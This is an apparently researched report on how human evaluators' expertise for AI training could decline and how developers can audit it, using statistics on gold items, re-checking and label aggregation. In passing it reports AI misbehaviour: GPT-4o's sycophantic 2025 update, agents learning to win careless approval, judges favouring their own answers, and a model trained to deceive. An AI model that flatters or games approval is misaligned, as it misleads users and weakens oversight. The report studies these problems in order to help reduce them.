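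A smaller profession and a less skilled one would cause different problems for AI developers. OpenAI's network of physicians has a few hundred members, so a developer could probably still fill a panel that size if the profession shrank by a fifth, though it might have to pay more. If every new member of the profession had learned less, higher pay would help only while enough older experts remained. The damage in either case would take years to show, because today's junior staff would not normally serve as senior evaluators for some time.

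Demand for people who can judge AI's work may be growing. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which completed code changes rose 98% while the time spent reviewing them rose 91%. Reviewing this code could give junior engineers useful practice if their employers let them do it and someone tells them what they missed.

### What might preserve skill

The most common recommendation is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Some of Anthropic's engineers already do a task by hand occasionally, even when they know Claude could do it. The advice is sensible, but none of these studies compared people who practised this way with people who did not. The last phase of the Norwegian trial comes closest to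 testing it. Doctors worked as well without AI as they had at the start, but nobody had shown that they lost any skill while using it, so the trial cannot show that working without it restored any.

The doctors in the Polish study already did about half of their examinations without AI. If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

Researchers have tested guided use of AI more thoroughly. The mathematics tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial used the same underlying model as the plain chatbot but largely removed the harm. However, students who used it did not clearly learn more than those without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes the same limit in earlier work on assistants that withhold answers, which prevented skill loss but did not improve on having no AI. Its own experiment instead gave people feedback that made them think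 about how they were using the assistant, and they then left less of the thinking to it.

Asking people to reflect is not always enough. Fan reviews a semester-long trial with 329 students in which feedback that only prompted students to think about their own work led to revisions 12.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for feedback that also gave specific directions. Beginners often did not know what to do with a question about their work, and probably needed to know more before they could answer it.

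Some good evidence supports simulated practice, though for a different kind of skill. In another trial in Fan's review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. Here the AI judged people's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The method could help train evaluators by giving them many cases with known errors. But if the AI also decides what counts as an error, trainees may learn to miss the same errors it does. Using cases with established answers would avoid this.

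### People who evaluate AI for training

None of these studies followed people who evaluate AI outputs for training. The closest work is a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A supervisor who is tired or has lost track of the work may approve an agent's plan because it reads well, when an alert supervisor might have questioned it. If developers train on these approvals, the agents learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval more likely.

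Each step of this argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the loop. Much of the research they cite concerns fatigue and inattention, which rest can cure. They recommend breaks and rotation for these problems, and regular unaided work to maintain knowledge of the subject.

The results from doctors and engineers may not apply directly to evaluators. A doctor who uses a detection tool does less of the searching, whereas an evaluator's whole job is to judge. Judging regularly could maintain their skill, but evaluators who pick the better of two answers usually never find out whether they were right. Specialists who evaluate AI part-time, such as practising physicians, also depend on the rest of their work to maintain their skill. If they rely heavily on AI in the clinic, any skill they lose there may also make them worse at rating its answers.

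Evaluators who use AI as an aid also risk learning less from their work. In Anthropic's trial, the engineers who relied on AI to find errors or check their code had the lowest quiz scores, at 24%, though there were only four of them, far too few to support a firm conclusion. An evaluator who asks one model whether another model's answer is correct does much the same thing. Using AI this way can improve today's labels, as it did for the annotators in the Skywork experiment, so a developer who looked only at label quality would not notice if the evaluators were learning less.

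## Records from deployed systems and the labelling industry

Most public information about feedback on deployed systems comes from the companies that collect it, and they choose what to publish. OpenAI published an unusually frank account after a failed update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked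 beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Reweighting the reward signals can reverse a preference even if no evaluator changes their mind. Suppose an honest criticism of a user's business plan gets 10 points from the primary signal and 0 from users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 10. The honest answer scores higher, 8 to 6.8, if clicks count for 20% of the reward, but lower, 6 to 7.6, if they count for 40%.

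Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

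The A/B test was weak evidence because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used to train the model. A model trained this way should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. If users generally like agreeable answers, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The episode does not show that anyone's expertise had declined. The testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, and some noticed a problem. The company failed in how it weighed their concern against mass approval.

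That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they often had, a vague feeling would be a poor reason to cancel a launch, but it would still have been a good reason to delay this one for a few days and find out what was bothering them.

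Users also helped expose the fault. OpenAI monitored their feedback after the release and knew by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Unlike a click, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may well help with flattery, which people can tire of, but it will do less to reduce factual errors that users never discover.

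OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the click signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects feedback from the public on a much larger scale than any panel of experts. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

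Arena (2026) used 5 million of these votes to train image generators. Developers also tune models to win votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and it can correct for style by adding a term to it. The method comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. With length as the only feature of style, the formula is:

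P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γz))]

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, and z is the difference in length between their answers divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. γ is estimated from the votes and measures how much voters favour length. If γ were 1, an answer twice as long as one from an equally strong model would win 58% of the time. The formula attributes that advantage to length and leaves the two models' strengths equal.

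Li and colleagues also corrected for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the factors it corrects for in its ranking, using an AI to classify tone. Meta's customised Llama 4 model was among those that fell after this correction. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

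A long answer may win because it is more thorough, in which case the correction for style takes away credit that the model deserved. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed voting site, notes that the original analysis could not tell whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. The correction also cannot detect factual errors. If two answers about methotrexate have the same length, layout and tone, it treats them the same even if one gives a fatal dose.

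In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. AI agents with web search checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary text conversations, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, of which 87% were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models' accuracy scores correlated positively but only weakly with their popularity, and most of the top models lost points as the ranking gave accuracy more weight.

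This correlation compares whole models, so it cannot show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. Voters also care about usefulness, and a model can avoid every false claim by refusing to provide any information. The accuracy score counts every claim equally, regardless of importance, so an answer with four harmless true claims and one false claim recommending a fatal dose would score 80%.

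Developers could ask voters to rate accuracy separately, much as Coyne recommends for paid annotators. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested separate ratings after finding that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate ratings made AI judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. A likely reason is that crowdworkers who cannot recognise an error will miss it even when asked specifically about accuracy.

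Public votes contain a good deal of information about models' ability. The economist Caoui estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and for 71% on coding tasks. Programmers can often run the code they receive, which may help explain the higher figure for coding.

### Expert questions and expert voters

Rankings change considerably on difficult prompts. In LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, an AI model picked out the 5.5% of prompts that seemed to come from experts. The top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on these prompts, compared with an average of 56 in random samples of the same size from all prompts.

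LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied on general prompts, with scores of 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440. On the usual scale, a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of the time. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

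LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. However, the AI's classification used only the prompts, so a student who pasted in an exam question could count as an expert. The gaps may also be wider because the models differ more in how well they handle difficult questions. Separating these explanations would require experts and laypeople to judge the same answers.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer because the researchers knew each voter's profession, which they took from the latest job title on the voter's résumé. They work for Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Across 108,176 comparisons, profession affected which models people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for the topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

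With so many comparisons, even a small effect would be statistically significant. The engineers also asked different coding questions than everyone else did, and the study had no answer key, so it cannot show that the engineers were better judges. Scale also has a commercial interest in the value of expert feedback.

A more useful finding for RLHF is that few questions came from people who worked in the relevant field. In a separate set of 583,043 prompts, healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the questions about health, and legal professionals wrote 3.7% of those about law and policy. If votes follow the same pattern, laypeople cast most of the votes on medical and legal answers. Scale's contributors are not a random sample of the public, so the shares could differ elsewhere.

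Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, take a more favourable view, arguing that users are the best experts on their own questions. This is true of a programmer asking about their own code, but much less true of a patient asking about a new prescription. Cai and Li acknowledge that developers cannot use the normal quality checks on users, because developers do not choose the questions and cannot make users judge the same answer twice.

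Individual voters also seem to disagree with the overall ranking, though much of the disagreement could be random error. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. These users had submitted only 59 different prompts on average, so each had seen a typical model about six times. The large gap between the two methods, which were applied to the same votes, is another reason for doubt.

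The great advantage of public voting for studying decline is that it has gone on for years. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) draws on Chatbot Arena, where the public judges fixed versions of many models repeatedly over many months, and concludes that voters' standards have risen. In signal detection terms, this is a change in threshold, which does not show whether voters have become better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The voters also change from month to month, so a trend among them need not reflect a change in any one person.

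### Paid specialists

Companies that once relied mainly on general annotators now also pay specialists, such as the physicians in OpenAI's network. Figures on pay are scarce. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters*, which is investor research, puts the rate for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs at $50 to $100 an hour through Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers. A contract or a survey of the workers would be stronger evidence.

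At $75 an hour, a ten-minute comparison costs $12.50, more than the $10 that Lambert puts at the high end for a single preference. Developers therefore have a reason to keep judgements short, and evaluators paid per item have a reason to hurry. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also worked under time limits, and they approved many wrong answers.

Common ways of screening evaluators would not reveal a loss of skill. On crowdsourcing platforms, a typical requirement is that clients have accepted at least 95% of a worker's earlier jobs, which is weak evidence of expertise if the clients could not judge the work. A résumé or licence is better evidence that someone once had the relevant knowledge, but a deskilled pharmacist has the same degree and job title as one who still checks doses by hand.

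### Evaluators who consult chatbots

An evaluator under time pressure can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used a language model on a task that involved summarising medical abstracts. That figure is a poor guide to how often specialists use chatbots to judge answers today, because it came from one small writing task when chatbots were far less capable.

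More recent evidence is indirect but suggests the practice would not be unusual. Many physicians already use OpenEvidence at work, so some who rate AI answers probably use it for that too. Some developers encourage such help, as in the Skywork experiment. Unauthorised use is harder to detect in a comparison than in a summary, because a rater who only clicks on a choice leaves no writing to examine.

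Copying a chatbot's verdict can improve feedback when the verdict is correct. In the earlier example in which 60% of evaluators notice a flaw, the sound answer wins 68% of comparisons. If a third of the evaluators instead copy a chatbot, that share rises to 79% when the chatbot detects the flaw, but falls to 45% when the chatbot misses it and picks the polished, flawed answer. In the second case, the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher.

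The second case is more likely when the chatbot is related to the model in training. Both may have learned the same error from the same text, and the chatbot will then approve the error that the evaluator was supposed to catch. The votes appear to the developer to come from many people, but a third of the votes come from one source that is not independent of the model.

AI judges may also favour their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this is not necessarily a bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies could not tell whether the preference reflected bias or quality, because they relied mainly on subjective tasks.

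Another possibility is that judges simply make mistakes on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often a judge wrongly voted for its own answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction. If an evaluator copies the judge's verdict, the judge's mistakes can end up in the feedback whether or not it favours itself.

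### What papers report about evaluators

Outsiders who want to know whether evaluators are becoming less expert must rely largely on published descriptions of them. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 annotation tasks. An AI model extracted the details, and it agreed with a human-checked sample about as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

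| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The figure for expertise appears to include tasks that the reviewers classed as needing no special knowledge, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Papers also describe expertise vaguely. Two people reading the same paper agreed on the annotators' level of expertise only 52.1% of the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and warn that this may make reporting look better than it is across the field.

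Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, and improved more slowly after 2022. Papers that used people to evaluate models consistently gave fewer details than papers that used them to build datasets, even though evaluating models is closer to what RLHF annotators do. The review covers academic papers, so it does not show how well companies document their annotators.

Even complete reporting by these standards would reveal little about whether evaluators' expertise had declined. The review's 26 categories record expertise as a broad level, such as high or medium, with no test score. They omit how long annotators spent on each item and whether they used a chatbot. If a 2018 paper and a 2025 paper both reported that three physicians judged the answers, readers could not tell whether the later group would have caught as many errors as the earlier one.

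## Tests of audits and statistical checks on evaluators

Readers cannot tell from a published description of three physicians how many errors they would catch, but a developer can test them. The developer can give them items with known answers, have an expert re-check their work, show them the same item twice, or estimate each person's reliability from the pattern of everyone's labels. Repeated items and statistical estimates take less work because they need no answer key, but on their own they cannot detect a misconception that most evaluators share.

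### Gold items

A gold item is a task with an independently established answer that the developer places among ordinary work to test the evaluator. For the two methotrexate answers, the developer can check which is right in a drug reference. If no reference exists, several experts can answer independently before they see the evaluators' verdicts, but the test then measures agreement with those experts.

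*DARC* (2026), a study of aligning models when people disagree, describes a typical arrangement in which about 10% of the items are checks, placed at random. Some are simple attention checks, and others are gold items, which have known answers. The researchers exclude annotators for failures such as straying too far from the answer key on more than 20% of gold items. With only ten gold items, such a rule would exclude 7% of evaluators whose real accuracy is 90%, and only 32% of those whose accuracy is 80%.

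Gold items work only if evaluators cannot recognise them, because otherwise they can save their effort for those items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a gold question must have a certain answer and the same format as ordinary questions. To find such questions, they use a reward model to estimate the chance that people would prefer one answer to the other, and keep the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%. Experts can then remove any unsuitable pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs when they considered only the 10% it was most confident about.

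The researchers tested this on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers, chose the safer answer in each, and earned a bonus for getting the two gold questions right. Half of them saw gold questions that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction, such as to select Response 2 for the bonus. With the disguised questions, people who passed judged 92.2% of the other pairs correctly, and people who failed judged 81.1% correctly. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions were better at separating good annotators from poor ones, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but this advantage could easily be chance, since each of the seven other pairs was worth 14 points of a person's score.

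A bigger problem for testing expertise is that the two disguised questions were easy. A reward model was more than 99.99% confident on both, and one asked how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. Questions like this can catch an evaluator who isn't reading, but a pharmacist who has forgotten how kidney failure affects methotrexate dosing would pass. The reward model may also have learned from evaluators with the same gap, in which case it could be confident about the wrong answer. A gold item for expertise needs an answer that can be confirmed in a drug reference but isn't obvious from reading the two responses.

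Bonuses cannot supply knowledge that annotators lack, and even their power to motivate effort is limited. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that when a bonus depends on a pass mark, annotators gain by reducing their effort until they are just above the mark. The risk that an annotator who works at the intended level fails through bad luck then shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n gold items. Increasing n from 69 to 690 would cut that risk only to about a quarter of its original value.

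### How many gold items an audit needs

Suppose an evaluator used to judge 90% of hard items correctly, and the developer wants to notice if this falls to 80%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The usual formula gives the number of gold items:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much a single result varies at each level of accuracy. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 250 items.

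All 69 items have to be hard enough to test expertise. If only one ordinary item in ten is that hard, the developer needs about 690 ordinary items with established answers and has to score the hard ones separately. If the developer used only the overall score, and accuracy on the easy items stayed at 98%, the fall would shrink to one point (from 97.2% to 96.2%), and detecting it would take about 1,900 items.

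The figure of 69 also applies only if the developer already knows the evaluator's earlier accuracy. If the developer has to measure both the earlier and the later accuracy, each round needs about 157 items.

If one item in twenty is a gold item, an evaluator has to judge 1,380 items to complete 69 gold ones. A full-time annotator who judges 1,000 a week would finish in a week and a half, but a specialist who judges 100 a month would take 14 months. Developers therefore need to give specialists a larger share of gold items or combine the results of several specialists.

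### Expert re-checking and repeated items

Companies often have a senior annotator or manager re-check a sample of each person's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with self-consistency monitoring, in which annotators unknowingly label some items twice. In their model, an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful annotator's choice follows the split of opinion in the population, so if 70% of people prefer answer A, the annotator picks it with a probability of 70%. The chances of a match are:

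match with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

match with the annotator's own earlier label = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

For a single pair, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. It is 1 if both are certain to prefer the same answer and 0 if at least one of them is equally likely to prefer A or B. The other term, δ, is the chance that a careful annotator still guesses.

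Suppose the annotator and the expert both have a 70% chance of preferring A on each pair, and δ is 0.1. The developer wants to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with the same error risks as before.

| | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert | 58% | 56.4% | about 5,900 |
| Matches own earlier label | 95% | 86% | about 50 |

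Re-checking does so badly here because even careful annotators often disagree with the expert on matters of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient test possible, which would need fewer items than this simple count of matches, would take 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator on three of four real preference datasets. It would take far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. They point out that a company able to pay experts to inspect a few hundred labels per annotator every week could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

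The advantage of repeated items depends on careful people giving the same label when they see an item again. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, crowdworkers did so only 74% of the time. If all of them were careful, δ would be about 0.5, and the number of items required in the second row of the table would rise from 50 to about 480.

Re-checking is much more useful on questions of fact. If a careful annotator picks the correct dose 95% of the time and the expert 99%, c is 0.88, so each re-check reveals about as much about carefulness as a repeated item does. Re-checking can also catch a careful annotator who is wrong, a case the model leaves out. Under the second formula, a pharmacist who firmly believes in daily methotrexate would be rated perfectly careful.

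*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an extreme example of consistent error in two small AI judges. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people. The more consistent judge scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average. Software repeats itself more easily than people do, so this experiment does not show how common consistent error is among human evaluators.

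Developers can also look for contradictions between comparisons, such as a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *CHEEMS*, a project on Chinese-language reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare five answers to each prompt in overlapping groups of three. They then searched the results for such loops and treated the answers in a loop as tied. This catches some careless judgements, but it misses someone who always picks the longest answer, because that rule never creates a loop.

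Evaluators may contradict themselves because of a flaw in the item they are rating. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using repeated ratings to find items that produce inconsistent answers. If many otherwise consistent evaluators change their answers on the same item, the developer should probably rewrite it before concluding that the evaluators are unreliable.

### Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

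When several evaluators label the same items, a developer can estimate how often each one errs without an answer key. The standard method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 for combining conflicting records about patients. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, sets it out in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from everyone's labels.
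2. Work out each evaluator's error rates as if those estimates were correct.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to evaluators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two trainees are each right 60% of the time. The pharmacist rejects a dose and both trainees approve it. The pharmacist's vote counts 9 to 1 for rejection, and the trainees' votes together count 2.25 to 1 for approval (1.5 × 1.5), so the odds are 4 to 1 that the dose is wrong. A majority vote would have approved it. Over many such items, the weighted result would be right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the majority vote.

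The Dawid–Skene method records each evaluator's errors in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the person gives each label for each true answer. It can therefore distinguish someone who approves wrong doses from someone who rejects correct ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the benefit in a simulation with three labels per item, in which evaluators missed one category more often than the other. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by each person's overall reliability.

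The Dawid–Skene method depends on evaluators' errors being independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. When evaluators make the same mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it on nine AI judges whose errors overlapped heavily. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the score only to 72.2%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

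According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), methods that estimate error rates without known answers are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about errors than methods that use a labelled sample, but the latter need a new sample for every application.

### Learning expertise during training

Dawid–Skene settles on one label per item before training begins. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each annotator's expertise while they train the model. For a question with K possible labels, they assume:

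P(annotator gives label y) = β × P(model gives label y) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the annotator's expertise. An annotator with a β of 1 labels as the model would, and one with a β of 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and every β together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If someone's labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, their β falls and their labels stop influencing the model.

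Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on text classification with labels from real crowdworkers. One dataset, WikiToxicity, asks whether comments by Wikipedia editors are toxic, neutral or healthy. These are the results for a model of 250 million parameters:

| Labels used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Dawid–Skene | 69.9% |
| Every label, unfiltered | 70.8% |
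| Every label, weighted by REALM | 73.1% |
| Correct labels | 74.4% |

The majority vote did worse than no filtering. When unreliable annotators win the vote, it discards correct minority labels that the model could have learned from. However, the researchers built the training pool from the 150 most and 150 least accurate annotators, which favors a method that detects expertise, such as REALM. On a fourth dataset, where all the annotators were trained and about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

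The researchers also simulated a pool of one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On four-option science questions that all three had labelled, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19.4%, worse than guessing, because the method had rated the two inaccurate annotators as reliable. Unfiltered labels gave 44.9% and REALM gave 56.6%.

REALM's most surprising result came from two-option questions about everyday physics, with the same three annotators but only one label per question. About 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model (780 million parameters) scored 26.3% with ordinary training and 76.5% with REALM, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels. Since most of the labels were wrong, REALM's accuracy presumably depended on what the model had learned before this training. A model that already knows pharmacology might likewise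 stay accurate when trained on labels from evaluators who don't, but this cannot help on questions where the model shares their error or has no relevant knowledge.

The estimates of expertise were less impressive. On those physics questions, REALM estimated the good annotator's β at 0.28, when the true accuracy was 90%. Ghiasvand and colleagues warn that expertise is hard to estimate when there are only two options, the usual format for preference comparisons. REALM also gives each annotator a single β for a whole task, so it can't show that a pharmacist is excellent on antibiotics but poor on kidney dosing, or was good in January but poor by December.

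### Paying evaluators to predict each other

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for cases where nobody can check the answers. In the simplest version, an evaluator earns a reward for giving the same answer as another evaluator chosen at random. More careful versions subtract the agreement expected from the two evaluators' general habits, so approving everything earns nothing.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. A separate model predicts one participant's answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant scores well if their answer makes the prediction more accurate. The researchers used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had earlier learned to deceive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model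 had only 0.135 billion parameters. They also prove that participants do best by reporting what they believe, which may be wrong, assuming either that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed or that the pool of participants is large and diverse.

Evaluators can also earn these rewards without doing the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. If everyone grades by length or by the number of grammatical mistakes, their grades match and nobody has to read for content. Gao et al. prove that when such low-effort signals exist, no scheme based only on evaluators' reports can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest reward. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) agrees that this criticism may be very strong, because many real settings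 have such signals.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler method than peer prediction. A trusted grader marks a random sample, and students receive a reward that depends on matching that grader on the sample and a fixed reward for the rest. For every peer-prediction scheme the paper considers, this method needs no more trusted marks than a combination of spot checks and peer prediction. The result suggests that AI developers should spend money on items with trusted answers before trying more elaborate payment schemes.

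### When most evaluators share a subtle bias

Suppose seven of ten evaluators overlook that failing kidneys make a normal dose of methotrexate dangerous, and approve answers that recommend it. They are careful, honest and right about most other drugs. Each check depends on an assumption that this bias can break:

| Check | Assumption that fails | Outside information that restores it |
|---|---|---|
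| Gold items | The answer key is right and covers the weak subject | Answers from drug references or patients' outcomes, including on kidney dosing |
| Expert re-checking | The expert does not share the evaluators' errors | An expert who has passed a test on the same subject |
| Repeated items | A careful judgement is a correct one | Known answers to some of the repeated items |
| Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent once the true answer is fixed | Known answers to some of the shared items |
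| REALM | Annotators' mistakes are random guesses | Known answers, or a model that already knows the subject |
| Peer prediction | What evaluators sincerely believe is true | Spot checks against trusted answers |

The labels on the kidney items are equally consistent with seven evaluators being wrong and three being right, or the reverse. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority, so it raises the estimated error rates of the three who are right, and each further round reinforces the mistake. A handful of gold items on kidney dosing would reveal the mistake, because the seven would fail nearly all of them. When evaluators have a large gap in knowledge, testing the right subjects matters more than having many items.

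A developer can use a small set of trusted labels to filter a larger set. Wen, Lou and colleagues had people label answers to 3,260 prompts, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to filter GPT-4o's labels on 27,861 prompts. If the people had shared a bias, the filter would have spread it to the larger set.

Someone who deliberately manipulates feedback can also pass many of these checks, for example by answering recognisable gold items honestly.

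### An audit that could detect declining expertise

None of these tests followed the same human evaluators long enough to detect a decline, but the results suggest how to build an audit that could. The gold items should come from errors that current models have made, with the correct answers taken from references or outcomes. The developer can try candidate items on educated non-specialists and keep the ones that most people miss. The audit also needs correct answers that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

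To measure change over time, the developer could split the gold items at random into two sets. Half the evaluators would take the first set now and the second a year later, and the other half would take them in the reverse order. If scores fall in both groups, the cause cannot be that one set is harder. Items from the newest models should be scored separately, to show whether the work has become too hard for the evaluators. Evaluators who normally use AI should record a judgement before they see its analysis, as annotators did in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents. They could then revise their answers, so the developer can measure both their unaided skill and the quality of the final label.

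Audits should report results separately for each subfield, because a good average can hide a weakness in one, such as kidney dosing. Testing one pharmacist on six subfields would take 414 gold items per round, which is unrealistic for a part-time specialist. But 23 pharmacists who each judge three kidney items would together provide 69 results. These results could detect a decline across the group, which does the most harm to a reward model, but they would not identify which pharmacists had declined. Each pharmacist should get different items, because 69 verdicts on the same three items would be weak evidence about kidney dosing in general.

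Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With six subfields and four rounds a year, testing at the 5% significance level has a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm a year even if nobody's skill has changed. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test with fresh items. A given subfield has a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests by bad luck.

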